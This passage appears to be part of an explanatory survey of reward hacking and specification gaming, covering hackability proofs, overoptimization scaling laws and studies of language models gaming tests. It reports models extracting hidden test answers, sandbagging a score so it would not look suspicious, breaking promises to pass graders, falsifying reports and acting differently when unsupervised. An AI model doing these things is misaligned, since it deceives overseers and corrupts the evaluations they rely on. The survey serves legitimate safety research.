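Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set contains every policy, including random ones, unless one of the rewards gives all policies the same value or the two rewards rank all policies identically. The argument is simplest for policies that may pick one plan at random and stick to it. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and mix them by following the best with probability m and the worst otherwise. Any third policy has the same value as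 some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If these two mixtures differed, the one halfway between them would score higher than the third policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Language models sample their responses at random, so the result applies to them. A proxy can rank every response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that writes the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that always writes the middle response raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.5. A proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it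 equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Skalse and colleagues also show that limiting the set to policies that already score well under the proxy does not make the proxy unhackable. However, their definition is deliberately strict. A proxy counts as hackable if switching between just one pair of policies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, even if the loss is tiny and no training run would make that switch. Hackability therefore shows that true reward can fall, but experiments are needed to measure how far.

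### The curves measured from 2022 to 2024

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human labellers, who would have been expensive, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels and optimised a policy against each proxy.

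They compared two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training of the policy. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

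d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The term with a describes the initial improvement, and the term with b the growing cost of the proxy's errors.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 148 samples, and the gain is 1. At 16 nats the gain has fallen to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies reached higher peaks, but the effect of the amount of preference data was less regular.

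DPO showed the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text, using DPO and two related methods. Quality first improved as the policy moved away from the reference model and then declined, often before the first pass through the preference data was complete. DPO's implicit reward, like a separate reward model, is unreliable for responses unlike those in its training data.

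### How much improvement the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a theory of the missing factor, the amount of preference data. They ask what is the most true reward a developer can achieve with M comparisons, whichever reward model the developer fits to them.

Their model leaves out almost everything about language. There is a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, independently of its reward. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more often useful for another. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. The reference policy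 chooses among the suitable answers without any information about their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons but may move at most K nats from the reference. Its gain Δ, the average true reward minus μ, then satisfies

Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. One bound comes from the limit on the KL divergence. For any positive number t, a standard inequality about KL divergence gives

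Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The second term comes from the normal distribution of the rewards under the reference policy. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimises the right-hand side and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). To reach high rewards, the policy has to concentrate on the rare responses in the upper tail, and the KL limit restricts how far it can do so.

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, whose average reward is μ. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM independent normal rewards, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2·log(2pM)). The exact bound is the inequality above with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Noise in the labels cannot raise this limit, so the same bound holds whether the labels always favour the better response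 or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, then 2pM = 6,000 and log(6,001) is about 8.7. The bound rises with K until K = 8.7 nats, where it reaches its maximum gain of 4.2 standard deviations. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons moves that point to 9.4 nats and raises the maximum gain by about 4%, to 4.3. Doubling the maximum gain to 8.3 would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

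To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses. With exact labels this gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K suitable responses from the set and picks the best. For large K and large p√(2M), the gain is at least about

σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

For a fixed p, the ratio between the two bounds approaches √2 as the dataset grows. The bounds are further apart in the worked example, where the lower formula gives about 2.0, because the construction ranks only 774 responses, whereas 300,000 comparisons could involve up to 600,000 responses.

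The theory explains a ceiling on the true reward, but not the fall. The proxy in the construction gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and one cannot rise while the other falls. A fall requires a less ideal reward model, and random errors may not be enough. If the proxy were the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as the true reward, selection would still raise the true reward by half a unit for every unit of proxy reward. The true reward falls when the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring responses.

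### Testing the effect of more data

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from a language model with 4 billion parameters. The large reward model labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of these comparisons, starting at 600.

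They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Best-of-n selection used up to 8,192 responses, which corresponds to about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest average true reward at any n, and compared four formulas for how this peak depends on M. The table gives the share of the variation that each formula explained for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels.

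| Formula fitted to the peak true reward | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| a + b·√(log M) | 99.2% |
| a + b·log M | 99.0% |
| a + b·√M | 80.3% |
| a + b·M | 57.1% |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish the two logarithmic formulas, because each is almost a linear function of the other over this range. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm. With noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the predicted formula explained 95–96% of the variation, and for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm did slightly better. Replacing best-of-n with the exponential weighting that defines the KL-penalised optimum gave similar results.

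The pattern held even though the true rewards for individual prompts did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. But the experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it does not show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much. It also reweighted samples instead of training a policy, and it used the true reward to find the best n, which developers normally cannot do because they lack the true reward.

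A developer also cannot calculate a safe KL divergence from the formula, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Under the formula, however, each doubling of the data allows about 0.69 nats (log 2) of additional useful optimisation. A developer who doubles the data and then optimises several nats further could therefore go past the point where the extra comparisons help.

### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

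Collecting new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model can counter an exploit, because labellers will see it and mark it down. But the policy then also determines which responses the reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can create a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the retraining reinforces them. They call the result alignment collapse.

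They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting its new data. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ∗(θ) for the reward model's parameters after retraining, the full gradient of the policy's objective J is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ∗/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which the paper calls the steering term, measures how a change in the policy would alter the retrained reward model and therefore the policy's future reward. Including it is equivalent to adding a bonus or penalty to each response's reward, based on how training on that response would change the reward model.

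The exact steering term does not obviously protect against exploitation, since it also favours responses that would lead the reward model to score the policy's outputs more generously. Gauthier and colleagues replace it with a simpler correction. For a reward model trained to predict true rewards directly, this is

−(r̂(y) − r(y))·‖∇r̂(y)‖²,

where the last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. It requires the true reward, so they also propose an estimate based on how the score changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

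The same formula shows that a collapse is not inevitable. If the labels are right, a training step on an overrated response lowers its score, as intended. A collapse therefore occurs only if something prevents these corrections from adding up to an accurate reward model. In the paper's simulations, the main cause was a reward model too small to represent the true reward accurately everywhere at once. Under ordinary retraining, a policy searching a ten-dimensional space approached the best point and then drifted away, but under the corrected version it reached that point. Giving the reward model more capacity substantially improved ordinary retraining.

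Gauthier and colleagues also tested the method on a language model with 1 billion parameters, over 500 rounds. Another language model supplied the preferences, and they trained only the final layer of the reward model on them. A separate model then compared the corrected and ordinary versions' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The corrected version won 440 comparisons and lost 256 when the correction was based on the preference-giving model. It won 242, lost 201 and tied 374 when the correction used an estimate that a developer could compute in practice. The correction therefore helped, but only modestly in its practical form. The comparisons cover only the finished models, so they do not show that the ordinary version got worse during training.

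### How an exploit spreads across prompts

Even with a fixed verifier, learning on one prompt can make an exploit more or less common on others. If the verifier gives every accepted response a reward of 1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses to a prompt by the same factor. The proportion of wrong answers among accepted responses therefore stays the same as in the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as a baseline and shows why actual training departs from it.

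Suppose a fraction u of prompts accept the same wrong answer and the policy currently passes the verifier with probability V on every prompt. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its advantage is 1 − V. Elsewhere its advantage is −V. If the policy gives the answer equally often on all prompts, and learning carries over equally between them, the average push on the answer's log-probability is proportional to

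u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

An exploit that works on half of the prompts thus becomes more common when the pass rate is 20% and less common when it is 90%. If an exploit works on every prompt, no prompt makes it less common. In a real network, u becomes a weighted share, in which a prompt counts for more if the policy often answers it wrongly and if updates from it transfer strongly.

Li and colleagues tested this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. There are 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. They first trained the network to give some of the wrong answers that the verifier would accept. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones, averaged over prompts. They then varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of accepted wrong answers per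 prompt constant.

When each exploit worked on only one prompt, reward training reduced the share of wrong answers to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When a single exploit worked on every prompt, the share of wrong answers averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. That share ranged from 2% to 56% between runs, so this result alone does not show that sharing the exploit across prompts made it more common than before training. The result was clearer with GRPO, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points for exploits that worked on one prompt and rose by 66 points for the exploit that worked on every prompt.

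To test whether shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The number of prompts on which an exploit worked then no longer made a clear difference. The direction of change also depended on the learning rate, and at high rates even exploits that worked on only one prompt spread. Nobody has measured the weighted share in a large language model, where a shared error is more likely to be a common way of cheating than an identical string.

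### How traits spread across environments

The same reasoning applies to broader habits, such as working out what the grader will reward and doing it, which researchers call reward-seeking. This can help with the task when the reward is accurate, but it favours exploiting the reward when the reward differs from what the developer intended.

A simple calculation shows how training selects for habits. Under natural policy gradient, the probability of each response in a tabular policy changes at the rate π(y)A(y). Let q be the share of responses with some trait, R₁ their average reward and R₀ the average reward of the others. Adding up the changes gives

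dq/dt = q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀).

A trait becomes more common whenever the responses that have it receive more reward on average, even if the trait did not cause the higher reward. If q is the probability that a response has the trait, the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), grow at the rate R₁ − R₀, where R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards of responses with and without the trait.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test explanations they had mostly argued in words. Van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments,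 including reward-seeking.

Some arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a training run can raise the log-odds of a useful trait by 20 in total. A shortcut specific to one environment starts at odds of 1 to 100 there, and reward-seeking starts at 1 to 1,000,000. If all the training takes place in one environment, both gain 20 and the shortcut stays ahead. If ten environments share the training equally, each specific shortcut gains only 2, which brings it to about 7% of responses in its environment. Reward-seeking still gains 20, because every environment contributes, and it reaches 99.8%. This calculation treats the traits separately and assumes that they bring equal rewards and that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar result with a toy model, in which enough variety in training allowed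 reward-seeking to dominate however rare it was at the start.

Varied training therefore gives a model more practice at general exploits, which earn reward in every environment, and less at narrow ones, which work in only one. It also discourages a narrow exploit if it resembles behaviour that other environments penalise.

### Why a flat proxy curve is a poor reason to stop

Developers often stop a run when its reward curve flattens. In the example with the rare exploit, this would be far too late. The true reward peaks near λ = 3, when the proxy has reached only about half of its maximum of 2. By the time the proxy flattens, the policy writes almost nothing but exploits.

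The true reward can also keep falling while the proxy curve is nearly flat. Along the path of KL-penalised optima, the slope of the proxy curve is the variance of the proxy reward. The slope of the true reward is its covariance with the proxy reward, which can be as large in magnitude as the product of the two standard deviations. If the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true reward has one of 1, the proxy rises at a rate of 0.01 while the true reward may fall at a rate of up to 0.1, ten times as fast.

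For pass-or-fail rewards, Li and colleagues measured how much true accuracy can differ when the reward curve is flat. They compared two repairs to a faulty verifier. Both repairs removed the same number of accepted errors, but one removed an exploit that worked on every prompt, while the other removed exploits that each worked on a single prompt. After further training, the verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in both cases. True accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the first repair at the standard learning rate and 38 points higher at a larger one.

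Retraining the reward model makes the curve even harder to interpret, because a jump or plateau afterwards may come only from a shift in the zero point of the scores.

A better rule is to track a separate measure of quality and keep the version of the policy from before that measure began to fall. Wahi advises researchers to state exactly what such an evaluation measures, since it also only approximates the true reward. A developer who uses it to choose among hundreds of versions will also start to favour versions that it overrates.

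## Examples of specification gaming, from game-playing agents to language models

Researchers were collecting examples of specification gaming well before language models could work as agents. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 by 2020, three of which have become classic examples.

| System | Intended task | Literal objective | What it did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in the game *Coast Runners* | Finish the race quickly | Points for hitting green blocks along the track | Circled, hitting the same blocks again and again | The reward's design |
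| Robot arm with Lego blocks | Put the red block on top of the blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face when the arm isn't touching it | Turned the red block upside down | The reward's design |
| Simulated robot hand | Grasp an object | Approval from a person watching through a camera | Hovered between the camera and the object | Human judgement |

The boat's designers used reward shaping, which rewards an agent for progress towards a goal. Ignoring discounting, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if a move from situation s to situation s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed measure of progress. Gains and losses then cancel when the boat returns to where it started, so circling earns nothing. The green blocks instead gave a fixed reward for each hit. If a loop passes three blocks worth one point each, every circuit adds three points. In a long enough game, this exceeds any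 bonus for finishing, so circling was the best policy under that reward and a better optimiser would only have found it sooner.

The Lego reward was flawed in a different way because it depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. If the two blocks are equally tall, turning the red block over raises that face as high as stacking it on the blue block does, so turning it over earns the same reward and is easier. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

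In the grasping task, people judged what they saw, so nobody had to write such a list of conditions. But hovering looked like grasping from the camera's angle.

Agents can also exploit bugs in the environment's code. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

Such a collection proves that these failures happen and have several sources. We can't estimate from it how often they happen, because nobody recorded the runs without exploits. Sixty cases could come from a hundred training runs or from a million. People are also more likely to pass on striking cases, and exploits that nobody noticed are missing. The list therefore can't show whether gaming has become more common. Krakovna and colleagues do give a reason to expect an increase, which is that a strong algorithm may find an intricate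 exploit that a weaker one would miss.

### Flattery and test-gaming in language models

Sycophancy in language models is similar to the hovering hand example. Developers want accurate and useful answers, but the reward measures whether people approve of the answers, and people like being agreed with.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the reward model scores an answer that agrees 0.5 higher than one that corrects the mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means that people choose the agreeable answer 62% of the time. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 agrees 99.3% of the time, so optimisation greatly amplifies the raters' mild bias.

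In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, cite OpenAI's flattering chat models as evidence that reward hacking persists despite many proposed remedies.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, describes two cases from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The intended task was to solve software problems, but the literal objective was to pass the automatic scoring. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In both cases, a flaw in the environment's code let the model reach information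 that the code was supposed to conceal.

A model can also game a score without touching any hidden file. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), describes a task scored by a noisy measurement. The model ran the same code repeatedly to get a good reading by chance, and its notes included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the lowest of eight readings is on average 7% below the true value, even if the code has not improved. The reward's design is at fault because it was based on the best reading instead of the average.

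Specification gaming does not always produce a suspiciously high score, so a monitor that looks only for implausibly good results can miss it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

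### What the measured rates depend on

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This made the model's ability hard to measure. METR normally reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating.

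| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

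Instructions in a prompt can strongly affect how often a model cheats, according to Anthropic figures reported by the technology website All Things How. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 both tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts. When the prompt told them not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in ordinary programming, where an honest solution usually exists.

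OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI modelled the test on an earlier real incident. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate that incident, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to about zero between two models. Such a drop could mean that the model has stopped cheating, or that it has learned to behave well in situations that resemble the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

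### A habit, a pursuit of reward or a misreading

The rate at which a model games its tasks does not explain why it does so. A model that changes its code to pass a faulty test may have learned a habit of special-casing failing tests, or it may be pursuing reward in general, which is called reward-seeking. It may also have misread its instructions and taken the test for what the user wants.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the model's instructions or its beliefs about the grader. Clearer instructions should stop gaming that comes from a misreading. If the model is pursuing reward, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. Gaming that comes from habit should persist after both changes. Gaming that stops after clearer instructions may not have come from a misreading, however, because a model that pursues reward may obey an explicit ban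 if it takes the ban as a hint about what the grader checks.

### Eight settings that leave room for gaming

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran the broadest of the recent tests, described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
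|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival assistant for Slack |
| Sales | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
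| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a harmful action that the prompt describes as highly rewarded |

The tested models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Each of these models gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. On average, gaming was most common in the easy programming problems, the sales task and the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score.

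The researchers compared four pairs of models with public weights, before and after training for reasoning, to see whether reinforcement learning contributes to gaming. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms (a 32% rise would take a rate of 10% to 13.2%). The average increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings, or about four times the original rate, and 43% in the others. The larger increase was in the kinds of task the models had practised most, as much of the reinforcement learning had used mathematics and programming problems.

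The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In three pairs, the earlier model did not reason in writing before answering, so the models differed in written reasoning as well as reinforcement learning. In the fourth pair, two versions of OLMo 3, both models reasoned and the increase was smallest. But the earlier version had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, two of the models with higher rates after training, and the later version was trained with DPO as well as reinforcement learning. Some of the earlier models also struggled to get far enough in the data-entry task to game it, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

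More reasoning had a weak effect on gaming. All six models in this comparison gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning. In the sales task, extra reasoning made the Claude models game less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more.

The researchers then tried two changes to the prompts. The first gave the model a way out of impossible tasks, such as skipping a file or ending the session. In the data-entry task, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, while the other models gamed about as often as before or slightly more. The second change explicitly banned the exploit. It reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7,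 whose rate was already low. Gaming fell to nearly zero in the sales task but only modestly in the programming tasks.

The sales result suggests that many of the invalid sales came from an ambiguous instruction. The original prompt called the quota the model's "top priority" and told it to avoid discounts over 10%. A model that recorded a sale at a 21% discount could have concluded that the quota came first. Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for the programming tasks, where the ban told the model not to hard-code test cases and to report any incorrect test.

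In the data-entry task, a model that invented a summary of a missing article may have done so out of a habit of filling in every field. The checker accepts any text of 200 to 500 characters for each file, so an honest note of that length explaining that the article was missing would also have passed, and the researchers would not have counted it as gaming. Inventing a summary therefore gained the model nothing over writing such a note.

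The measured rates are biased slightly upward in the customer-service and email settings. In both settings, the measurement compares two frequencies and counts a negative difference as zero, so chance variation can push the average up but not down.

### Gridworlds with a visible and a hidden reward

Specification gaming is easier to study when the true reward is known. Çağatan and Zhao adapted nine small grid environments that DeepMind researchers had designed in 2017 for other kinds of agent. The language model receives the grid as text and chooses a move at each step. Five of the environments have both an observed reward that the agent can collect and a hidden reward that measures what the designers want.

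The researchers first ran four models without further training for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the hidden reward.

| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
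| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

Boat Race is a miniature version of the *Coast Runners* problem. Arrow tiles around a track reward the agent for moving in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. At one point, GPT-5-mini began stepping onto an arrow tile and back off it repeatedly. It wrote in its reasoning that it was oscillating, but it carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

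Some low scores in the table don't show gaming. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned an observed reward of −19.9 in Boat Race, which is too low for the model to have been exploiting that reward. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalty tile. The observed reward deducts points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always deducts them. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They ignored the safety rule, but a model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the longer route when the supervisor was present.

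The prompts include the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves, but not the goal or the rewards, so misreadings are likely. In Safe Interruptibility, for example, a tile marked I may shut the agent down, and the designers want the agent not to resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

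To check whether models failed because they weren't told the goal, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. The model's hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. Stating the goal closed 54% of the gap between the two models, so not knowing the task accounted for at least half of Instruct's shortfall, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause.

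### What training did in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, all four settled on the back-and-forth exploit. The 7-billion and 14-billion models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near zero.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a reward of about 24 by completing laps, so completing laps earns at least as much as the exploit, even under the flawed reward. The trained models stalled on the exploit because they never sampled a full lap that GRPO could reinforce.

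The result was different in Absent Supervisor, where the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden reward of about 25. The high observed reward shows that it rarely incurred the supervisor's penalty, and the lower hidden reward shows that it still crossed the forbidden tile when the supervisor was away. This suggests that training had taught it to behave differently when watched, which the starting models had not done. Training still raised both rewards above those of the starting models, which had all scored near the minimum.

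In a third environment, Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, perhaps because both end the episode. The agent loses a point for every step, so drowning early scored better than wandering, and GRPO reinforced the mistake. This is a stall at a poor local maximum rather than specification gaming, because the observed and hidden rewards are identical here. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model escaped the local maximum and came close to the maximum score.

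Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, and none worked. They scored individual steps instead of whole episodes, asked the models to explore, and showed them ten past steps instead of two. Asking the models to explore delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A bonus for randomness had almost no effect at a coefficient of 0.01 and made the models incoherent at 0.1. These were small models in simple worlds, and the researchers have not shown that the results carry over to agents that write software or use tools.

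### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues test directly whether a model is pursuing reward, which neither of the previous two studies does. They change what the model believes its grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because capable models may recognise the test. In one trial, a model chose what users wanted, saying that graders would reward it. The researchers therefore trained the models further on invented articles, memos and forum threads, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe a world in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of Python code. They never describe an AI model acting on this information, so the models have no example to imitate.

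A change in behaviour could still have an innocent explanation. If the grader rewards a certain style, a model that cares only about users might infer that users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers gave the grader and another authority, such as the developer, opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards a feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse. The measure is

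(rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the developer wants f).

| Kind of model | Rate of f when the grader rewards it | Rate of f when the developer wants it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows the developer | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Has a fixed habit of using f | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training did not fully reverse this.

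They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the publicly released model. The features were harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other evaluations.

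In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then has to break that promise to finish its work. The task also allowed a more serious test, in which the invented documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise when the preferences are reversed | Ratio of the odds |
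|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a fixed habit of cutting corners cannot explain its results. It also understood what its developers wanted. In one example, the model recalled in its reasoning that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, considered what the grader would mark as a pass, and described its own plan as deception. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, which is consistent with it already assuming that graders reward finished work. A second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

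Counting how often the models reasoned about graders would probably not have shown this change. On separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in nearly the same share of transcripts (30% and 32%).

The same method can test whether training on one exploit teaches only that exploit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. How a model builds a list in Python is a choice of style unrelated to editing test files. On that choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first model seems to have learned to please graders in general. The evidence for the second is much weaker, which agrees with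 Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Further training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways, although these changes could explain the trend only if they affected late checkpoints more than early ones. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. If it found no difference in a new model, researchers could not easily tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

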